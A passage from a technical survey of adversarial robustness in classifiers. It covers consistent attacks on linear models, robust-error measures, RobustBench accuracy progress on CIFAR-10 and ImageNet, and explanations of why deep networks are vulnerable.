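Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but not the true score w₀·x, and inconsistent if it changes the true score. Raghunathan and colleagues had earlier used "consistent" for any perturbation that leaves the probability of each label unchanged. Donhauser and colleagues had also restricted attackers to directions at right angles to the true weights.

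That restriction follows from the definition. The true score of x + δ is w₀·x + w₀·δ, so it stays the same only if w₀·δ = 0. To see how far such a δ can move the learned score, split w into a part along w₀ and a part perpendicular to it:

w⊥ = w − (w·w₀/‖w₀‖₂²) w₀

The part along w₀ contributes nothing to w·δ, so w·δ = w⊥·δ. For an l2 attacker this is at most ε‖w⊥‖₂ in size, and a perturbation of length ε along w⊥, in the direction that moves the score towards zero, reaches the limit. It is perpendicular to w₀, so the definition permits it. A consistent attack therefore exists exactly when

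ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|

The unrestricted attacker needs only ε‖w‖₂ ≥ |w·x|, where equality is enough because, as before, an input on the decision boundary counts as an error. In the example, ‖w‖₂ is 1 and w⊥ is (0, 0.6), so the unrestricted attacker needs a budget of 0.38 and the consistent attacker 0.38/0.6 ≈ 0.63.

The ratio ρ = ‖w⊥‖₂/‖w‖₂ equals √(1 − c²), where c is again the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weights. At c = 0.95, ρ is 0.31, so a consistent attacker needs 3.2 times the budget of an unrestricted one. At c = 1, ρ is 0 and a consistent attacker cannot change the classifier's prediction with any budget.

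For other norms, the most an attacker can change the score is ε times the smallest dual norm of w − κw₀ over all numbers κ, because subtracting a multiple of w₀ from w doesn't change w·δ for these perturbations. This can be less than ε times the dual norm of w⊥. For w₀ = (2, 1) and w = (2, 3), the l1 norm of w⊥ is 2.4, but w − w₀ = (0, 2) has an l1 norm of 2, so an l∞ attacker can change the score by at most 2ε.

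### Three measures of error

Vilucchio and colleagues compare the usual robust error with two narrower measures. The consistent robust error allows only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged, and the consistent boundary error also excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Each measure is at most as large as the one before it. The consistent robust error equals the standard error plus the consistent boundary error.

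For Gaussian inputs without label noise, the consistent robust error at budget ε equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller budget ρε. The formulas from the previous section therefore give all three. For independent features of variance 1 and an l2 attacker with ε = 0.5, they are:

| c | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
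| 0 | 50% | 19.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 18.4% | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 17.5% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% |

As c rises from 0.95 to 1, the classifier stops making real mistakes and the consistent robust error falls from 17.5% to zero, but the robust error hardly changes.

### Why consistent attacks persist

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the learned score is Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw. The share of inputs on which a consistent l2 attack exists is therefore

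2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖₂/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1

At c = 0.95 in the table's setting, this is 12.4%, compared with 38.3% for unrestricted attacks. It is higher than the consistent boundary error of 7.4% because it also counts inputs where the attack corrects a classifier's mistake.

The formula also shows that stray weight does most harm in directions where the data barely vary, as in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting.

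The share is positive whenever c is below 1. Part of the gap between c and 1 comes from the learning method and shrinks with better tuning, and the rest comes from the data. If the true weights can take any real values, even the best estimator has c below 1 at every finite ratio of examples to features, n/d. Its standard error shrinks in proportion to d/n but never reaches zero. Discrete weights, such as 1 and −1, can be an exception, because a learner may recover them perfectly once n/d passes a threshold, and consistent attacks then disappear.

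In the table's setting, ρ is about π times the standard error when that error is small. A classifier with a standard error of 1% thus has a ρ of about 0.03, and a consistent attacker needs about 32 times the unrestricted budget.

### More examples and more features

With the penalty and the training budget tuned, all three errors fell steadily as n/d grew. The robust and consistent robust errors started at the same value, but the consistent robust error fell faster because more data bring c closer to 1. At equal rescaled budgets, l2 attacks did more damage than l∞ attacks. The rescaling partly explains this, because it limits each feature's change under l∞ to ε/√d, so the whole perturbation has an l2 length of at most ε.

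Vilucchio and colleagues study overparameterisation with a model in which d hidden variables determine the label and the learner receives p features. When p exceeds d, the first d features are the hidden variables plus noise, and the others are pure noise. The noise in each feature has variance 1/p, so it shrinks as features are added. The attacker changes the hidden variables without changing the true score.

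No single p was best for every amount of data. As p/n grew over a moderate range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed flat or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. Better standard accuracy must have outweighed the increase in correct predictions that an attacker could flip. A two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends. On pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, labeled by a known linear rule, the consistent boundary error again rose with p, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples.

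The paper also derives a reversal for extremely large p, where the consistent robust error rises towards Φ(ε) and the consistent boundary error falls towards Φ(ε) − ½. These are the values for c = 0, so the standard error would have to approach 50%. A simple calculation contradicts this for the rule that averages yx over the training examples, which logistic regression approaches under a very strong ridge penalty. With n = d, the cosine between this rule's weights on the hidden variables and the true weights is about 0.62. As p grows, the noise in different inputs becomes nearly perpendicular, so the pure-noise features matter less and less for new inputs. The rule's standard error therefore approaches 29%. Simulations support the trends at moderate p, but the reversal probably reflects a scaling error in the equations.

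### Keeping the label instead of the score

A consistent attack must keep the true score fixed, which is stricter than keeping the true label. For the learned weights (0.8, 0.6), the budgets needed to fool the classifier are:

| Input | Any perturbation | True label unchanged | True score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

For the second input, the smallest perturbation that crosses the learned boundary doesn't cross the true one. The usual robust error correctly counts this attack, but the strict definition excludes it. The strict definition also excludes all the directed attacks that Clarysse and colleagues studied, which weaken the true signal without reversing it. The consistent errors are therefore lower bounds on a model's vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the robust error is an upper bound. Vilucchio and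 colleagues suggest allowing small changes in the true score as a compromise. When labels are random, keeping the score fixed preserves the probability of each label, but not necessarily the label itself.

Suggala and colleagues had earlier proposed the looser rule. They choose a reference classifier, such as a person, and count a perturbation only if the reference assigns the same label before and after it. There is no trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness if the reference is the Bayes classifier. This follows almost directly from the definition, because perturbations that change the Bayes classifier's label are not counted. There can be a trade-off if the reference is less accurate than the Bayes classifier, as a radiologist might be.

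They also show when the usual definition does no harm. In their example, inputs fill two squares whose nearest sides are 2 apart, and the label matches the square 70% of the time. For l∞ budgets up to 1, no attack can move an input past the midline, and adversarial training still achieves the lowest possible standard error, 30%. For budgets above 1, the standard error can rise.

An accurate classifier can be vulnerable even to perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have variance 1 in every feature and means ±μ, where μ has length 3 and lies entirely in a few useful features. A classifier uses the correct weights μ on these features but also puts a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each of 10,000 irrelevant ones. Its standard error is 0.22%, compared with the best possible 0.13%. An l∞ attacker with ε = 0.18 can shift the classifier's score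 by 18 through the irrelevant features alone, without changing the score under the correct weights. A typical margin is 9, so the error rises to 99.8%. Suggala and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

### Mistakes near the true boundary

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a data set in which a computer can recompute the true label after an attack. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself. A deep network trained on 66 million images reached a standard accuracy of 98.75%. Attacks that changed pixels reduced this to 12.86%, and often succeeded on curves with an obvious crossing. When attacks could change only the parameters that generate the curve, accuracy on the recomputed labels remained at least 94.8%.

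The errors left under the second attack tended to lie near the true boundary, where people also find the curves ambiguous, and the researchers consider these errors excusable. Training on images with added noise had a similar effect on pixel attacks. But real attackers can also use images that the original process could not have generated, so the 94.8% applies to a weaker threat.

### Classifiers that change too little

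A classifier can also fail by keeping its prediction when the true label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. The usual robust error counts the unchanged prediction as correct and a switch to the new label as an error, because it uses the original label for every perturbation within the budget.

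Researchers searched for small changes that turn one MNIST digit into another, using the nearest training image of a different class after slight shifts and rotations. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new label. With changes limited to an l∞ norm of 0.4, the automated search succeeded on 37% of digits and hand editing on 88%.

One published network has been proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under every perturbation of this size. It gave the automated examples their original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even where people no longer accept it. On the successful automated examples of this size, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, and the robust networks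 did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

Overly robust classifiers can still do well on test data if the data contain a robust shortcut. In a simplified version of a model by Tramèr and colleagues, the first feature is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label in 95% of the collected data, but hardly at all elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, but changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can reverse the true label without affecting the prediction. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a similar shortcut for recognising an 8.

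Randomising such shortcuts during training can help. Networks trained on slightly rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. Finding a better distance than an lp norm is also difficult. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts inputs with the same true label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

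## The gap in deep networks and the limits of the linear account

The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 correctly classifies 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 44% under AutoAttack with l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The best networks now reach about 96% and 75% on the same test. Since both accuracies rose, the way researchers trained early robust networks must have caused much of their loss in standard accuracy. Whether the rest of the loss is avoidable depends on the data and the kinds of classifier allowed.

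### From 44% to 75%

The RobustBench leaderboard records most of the steps. The last row of the table comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). It uses a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. The table's accuracies under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
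|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Robust self-training with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million synthetic images, larger network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Vision transformer, synthetic images (Wu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

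TRADES follows from Zhang and colleagues' split of the robust error into standard error and boundary error. For each training input, it minimises

ordinary loss at x + β × largest change in the network's output within the budget

The first part of the TRADES loss represents the standard error and the second represents the boundary error. Only the first part uses the label, so the second penalises any instability, even where a small change to the input would correct a wrong prediction. Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, the TRADES network's accuracy was 2 points lower on standard inputs and 9 points higher under attack.

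With plenty of data, adjusting the weight β does little to trade standard accuracy for accuracy under attack, which is its intended purpose. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 3 on a smaller transformer, standard accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.4% and accuracy under attack rose by only 0.1 points. Raising β further to 6 lowered both.

Additional data made a much larger difference. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and synthetic ones from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With real images only, standard accuracy was 77.2% and accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. With nine synthetic images for every real one, they rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers need more data than convolutional networks, so the effect may be unusually large here. Still, a gain of about 17 points on both measures is what one would expect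 if the network had too few examples, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model.

To find out how far more data and larger networks could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic data sets of different sizes and qualities. They fitted the results with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The fit showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation as an earlier one with 267 million, did about 1 point better under attack.

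The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end 2024 GPUs. The forecast is extrapolated from one architecture and one training method, and a better method could change it.

### What robustness still costs

The gap between standard and robust accuracy differs widely between data sets. The table adds an ImageNet network from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which reports the network's accuracy on 1,000 images. The network is strong but not necessarily the best.

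| Data set and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.0% | 86.1% | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% | 38.4 |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | Reznik and colleagues | 79.7% | 62.3% | 17.4 |

ImageNet is harder to classify than CIFAR-10, but its usual perturbation budget is half as large, so its smaller gap does not mean its networks are more robust. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes instead of 10, with a tenth as many training images per class.

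The gap compares the standard and robust accuracy of one network. Someone deciding whether to use a robust network also wants to know how much more accurate an ordinary one would be on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 robust networks. Where a figure was available for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under l2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 under l∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

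These averages include weak networks from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under l∞ had a mean standard accuracy of 93.7%, while the best ordinary classifier in the comparison had 99.5%. The 5.9-point difference reflects differences in architecture as well as training. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier, and it is more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained WideResNet in the first table.

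Small differences at the top of the ranking call for some caution. One network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lowered the figure to 73.1% after using an attack that accounted for an operation the designers had added to an already trained network. The transformer's 75.0% also comes from AutoAttack alone, though a standard transformer has no such component to interfere with the attack.

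### When the family of classifiers forces a choice

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example where the trade-off comes from restricting the learner to simple classifiers. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. This is Schmidt and colleagues' second model with a known pattern, so there is nothing to learn and no shortage of data.

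Consider a linear classifier that adds up k of the features. Each feature contributes 0.02 to the average margin, and an l∞ attacker with ε = 0.03 can remove 0.03. Adding features makes the classifier more accurate, because their errors cancel, but it also makes the attacker's work easier:

| Features used | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 101 | 58.0% | 42.2% |
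| 2,501 | 84.1% | 30.2% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 40,001 | 99.997% | 2.3% |

Nakkiran proves that a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy exists among linear classifiers whose weights, like these, are all 0 or 1. No linear classifier is both accurate and robust on these data, but a nonlinear one can be if it first rounds every feature to 1 or −1, as in Schmidt and colleagues' model. With 40,001 features, its standard and robust accuracy are both 99.997%.

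Rounding is an easy repair, but a second construction shows that a robust classifier sometimes has to be much more complex than an ordinary one. The input is a random string of n bits, and the label is some function g of the string. One extra feature is either 0 or ε, depending on the label. A classifier that reads only this feature is always right, but an attacker with budget ε can make the feature useless. A robust classifier then has to compute g from the string, and for some functions this takes time exponential in n. Nakkiran accepts that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but a function too hard for networks of the size in use would have the same effect.

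Fawzi and colleagues had also blamed inflexible classifiers, using their images of vertical and horizontal lines. For 2 × 2 images, their quadratic classifier amounts to the sign of

(x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

where x₁ and x₄ are opposite corners, and so are x₂ and x₃. Making every pixel slightly brighter defeats the linear classifier but cancels in both differences here. To change the sign, the attacker has to make two opposite corners equal, which changes the image visibly. For linear classifiers, the limit on the average distance to the boundary comes from the class means. For quadratic classifiers, it comes from the average products of pairs of features, which can differ greatly between classes even when the means are the same.

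The same pattern appeared when they trained SVMs to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. The linear SVM had a test error of 7.0% and an average distance of 0.08 to its boundary. A quadratic one had 1.0% and 0.19, a cubic one 0.6% and 0.24, and the best SVM with a Gaussian kernel 0.5% and 0.32. The more flexible classifiers were thus more accurate and harder to fool. (For the nonlinear SVMs, the distances come from a search that can miss smaller perturbations, so they may be too large.)

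Deep networks are far more flexible than any of these SVMs but are still easy to fool after ordinary training, so flexibility alone does not make a classifier robust. The ordinarily trained network in RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10, has 0.0% accuracy under attack. The same architecture, adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, has 92.4% standard accuracy and 67.3% accuracy under attack. The architecture can therefore represent a much more robust classifier than the one ordinary training produced.

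### Whether image classes are far enough apart

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, no attacker can bring two inputs from different classes to the same point, and some classifier is perfect on both measures. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest l∞ distance between any two training images with different labels, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images:

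| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance between classes is more than twice the attacker's budget. The classifier in the proof assigns an input to the class whose region is nearest. If the regions are at least 2r apart and the attacker moves an input by less than r, the input remains less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays correct.

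Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods. In their experiments, the methods that produced the most robust networks also had large differences between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed these differences for two of the methods and improved test accuracy with and without an attack.

The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because images in a finite sample are far apart almost regardless of how the classes are distributed. For example, 50,000 images of random noise, each with 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, would pass the separation test even if they were labeled by coin toss, because any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some value. Yet nobody could predict the label of a new image better than chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge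 that their measurements do not establish separation for the full distribution, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare.

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the classes do come closer together than the sampled images. The smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes in the table is about 54/255. Yet attacks limited to 8/255 produced 2,629 images that fooled the study's best network, and three of the researchers and GPT-4 judged that 727 of these no longer showed their original class. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the human judges chose the same wrong class. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

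### What overlapping classes force on every classifier

Where classes overlap or come within the attacker's reach, the earlier impossibility results apply to deep networks as much as to linear classifiers. A network of any size gives identical inputs the same label, so the attack in Tsipras and colleagues' proof works against it too. For the Gaussian classes with a trade-off, a network could at most match the best linear rules. More data and better training cannot change the limit that the distribution sets, though they bring a learner closer to it.

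These theorems hold for explicitly specified distributions. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so whether a similar limit applies to them, and how severe it is, remains an empirical question.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the Bayes boundary and the boundary with the lowest robust error among all possible classifiers, for a broad range of distributions. The result assumes that the class densities vary smoothly near the Bayes boundary and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Within any bounded region, the two boundaries are then at most a constant times √ε apart. If the Bayes boundary is also smooth, with no corners, they are at most a constant times ε apart.

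Corners in the boundary cause the difference between the two rates. A longer boundary tends to increase robust error, because inputs near any part of it are within the attacker's reach. If the Bayes boundary has a sharp tip, cutting off the tip shortens the boundary but adds a few errors. For small ε, the best cut has a size of order √ε. A smooth boundary has no tip to cut off, but a circular one still shrinks by an amount of order ε.

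The theorem therefore limits how far the boundary moves but does not show that it can stay in the same place. In the earlier Gaussian example with a 20% minority class, the most accurate threshold was 0.693. At ε = 0.1 the most robust threshold is 0.770, and choosing it lowers standard accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. At ε = 0.5 it is 1.386, and the loss is 2.5 percentage points. When ε is small, the loss is very small but not zero. It grows roughly with the square of the distance the threshold moves, because the two classes are equally likely at the Bayes boundary and their probabilities diverge gradually on either side.

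The theorem also does not bound the gap between standard and robust accuracy. When Gaussian classes are equally common and have equal variance, the best boundary is the same with or without an l2 attacker, but the gap was still 13.6 points at ε = 1.

For images, the constants matter more than the rates. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of features. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 features, and multiplying this by ε = 0.031 gives about 95, but no two images can differ by more than 1 in any value. The bound is therefore useless at this budget unless the remaining factor is below about 0.01. A version of the theorem for finite training sets requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

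For CIFAR-10, progress on the leaderboard is better evidence than any of these theorems. More images and better architectures raised both standard and robust accuracy, which would have been impossible if networks had already reached the limit set by the data. Most of the early loss of standard accuracy was therefore avoidable. Some of the last few points of loss may disappear with better training, and some may come from attacks that change what an image shows.

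### How well the linear explanation fits deep networks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the weakness of deep networks to their nearly linear behaviour. Its main evidence was that a single step along the gradient often fooled them. It also cited transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network often fools another, as expected if both learned similar weights.

One-step attacks show that the linear approximation is good enough to find many errors, and comparing FGSM with PGD roughly indicates how many it misses. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 31 points of accuracy under FGSM and 41.5 under 20-step PGD. The single step therefore caused about three quarters of the loss that PGD did, whereas on a linear classifier it would have caused all of it.

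Transfer is less general than the early results suggested. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that FGSM and PGD perturbations computed for vision transformers fail to fool ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and vice versa. The linear explanation is consistent with this result, since two linear classifiers with different weights have different worst perturbations, but it then needs a separate reason why some networks learn similar weights and others do not. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation has a similar difficulty, because it predicts that different networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data.

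The evidence from curvature is harder to reconcile with the original claim. After catastrophic overfitting, a network is far from linear, yet PGD fools it every time, so a network can be vulnerable without being close to linear. Being close to linear is also not enough to make a network vulnerable. RobustBench lists a network trained to have less curvature in its loss, with 38.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another trained to keep its loss close to linear around each input, with 52.8%, compared with 0.0% for the ordinary network. If linear behaviour were itself the problem, training for more of it should not have helped.

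The flipping distance of a linear classifier is large when the weights are small relative to the margins. The same holds approximately for a network that is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, with the gradient in place of the weights. Such a network is vulnerable when its gradient is large compared with the predicted class's lead over the other classes. The linear account describes well how an attacker exploits a large gradient, but it does not explain why ordinary training produces one.

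Other explanations try to fill that gap by looking at what networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues point to patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. Tanay and Griffin point to large weights in directions where the data hardly vary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features' representations overlap. These causes can operate together, and any of them could produce the large gradients that a linear attack exploits.

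Adversarial training changes the learned features, but less cleanly in deep networks than in the linear models. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training removes the weak features and leaves the one that represents what people see. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust ImageNet networks classify as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each picture showed. Four networks matched individual participants' answers 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them 85% to 87% of the time.

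The figures near 50% are less informative than they seem, because the two networks gave opposite answers on every picture and their average agreement with people had to be 50%. The researchers avoided this problem by testing 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Evidently, the networks still used some features that people do not, despite their resistance to small pixel changes.
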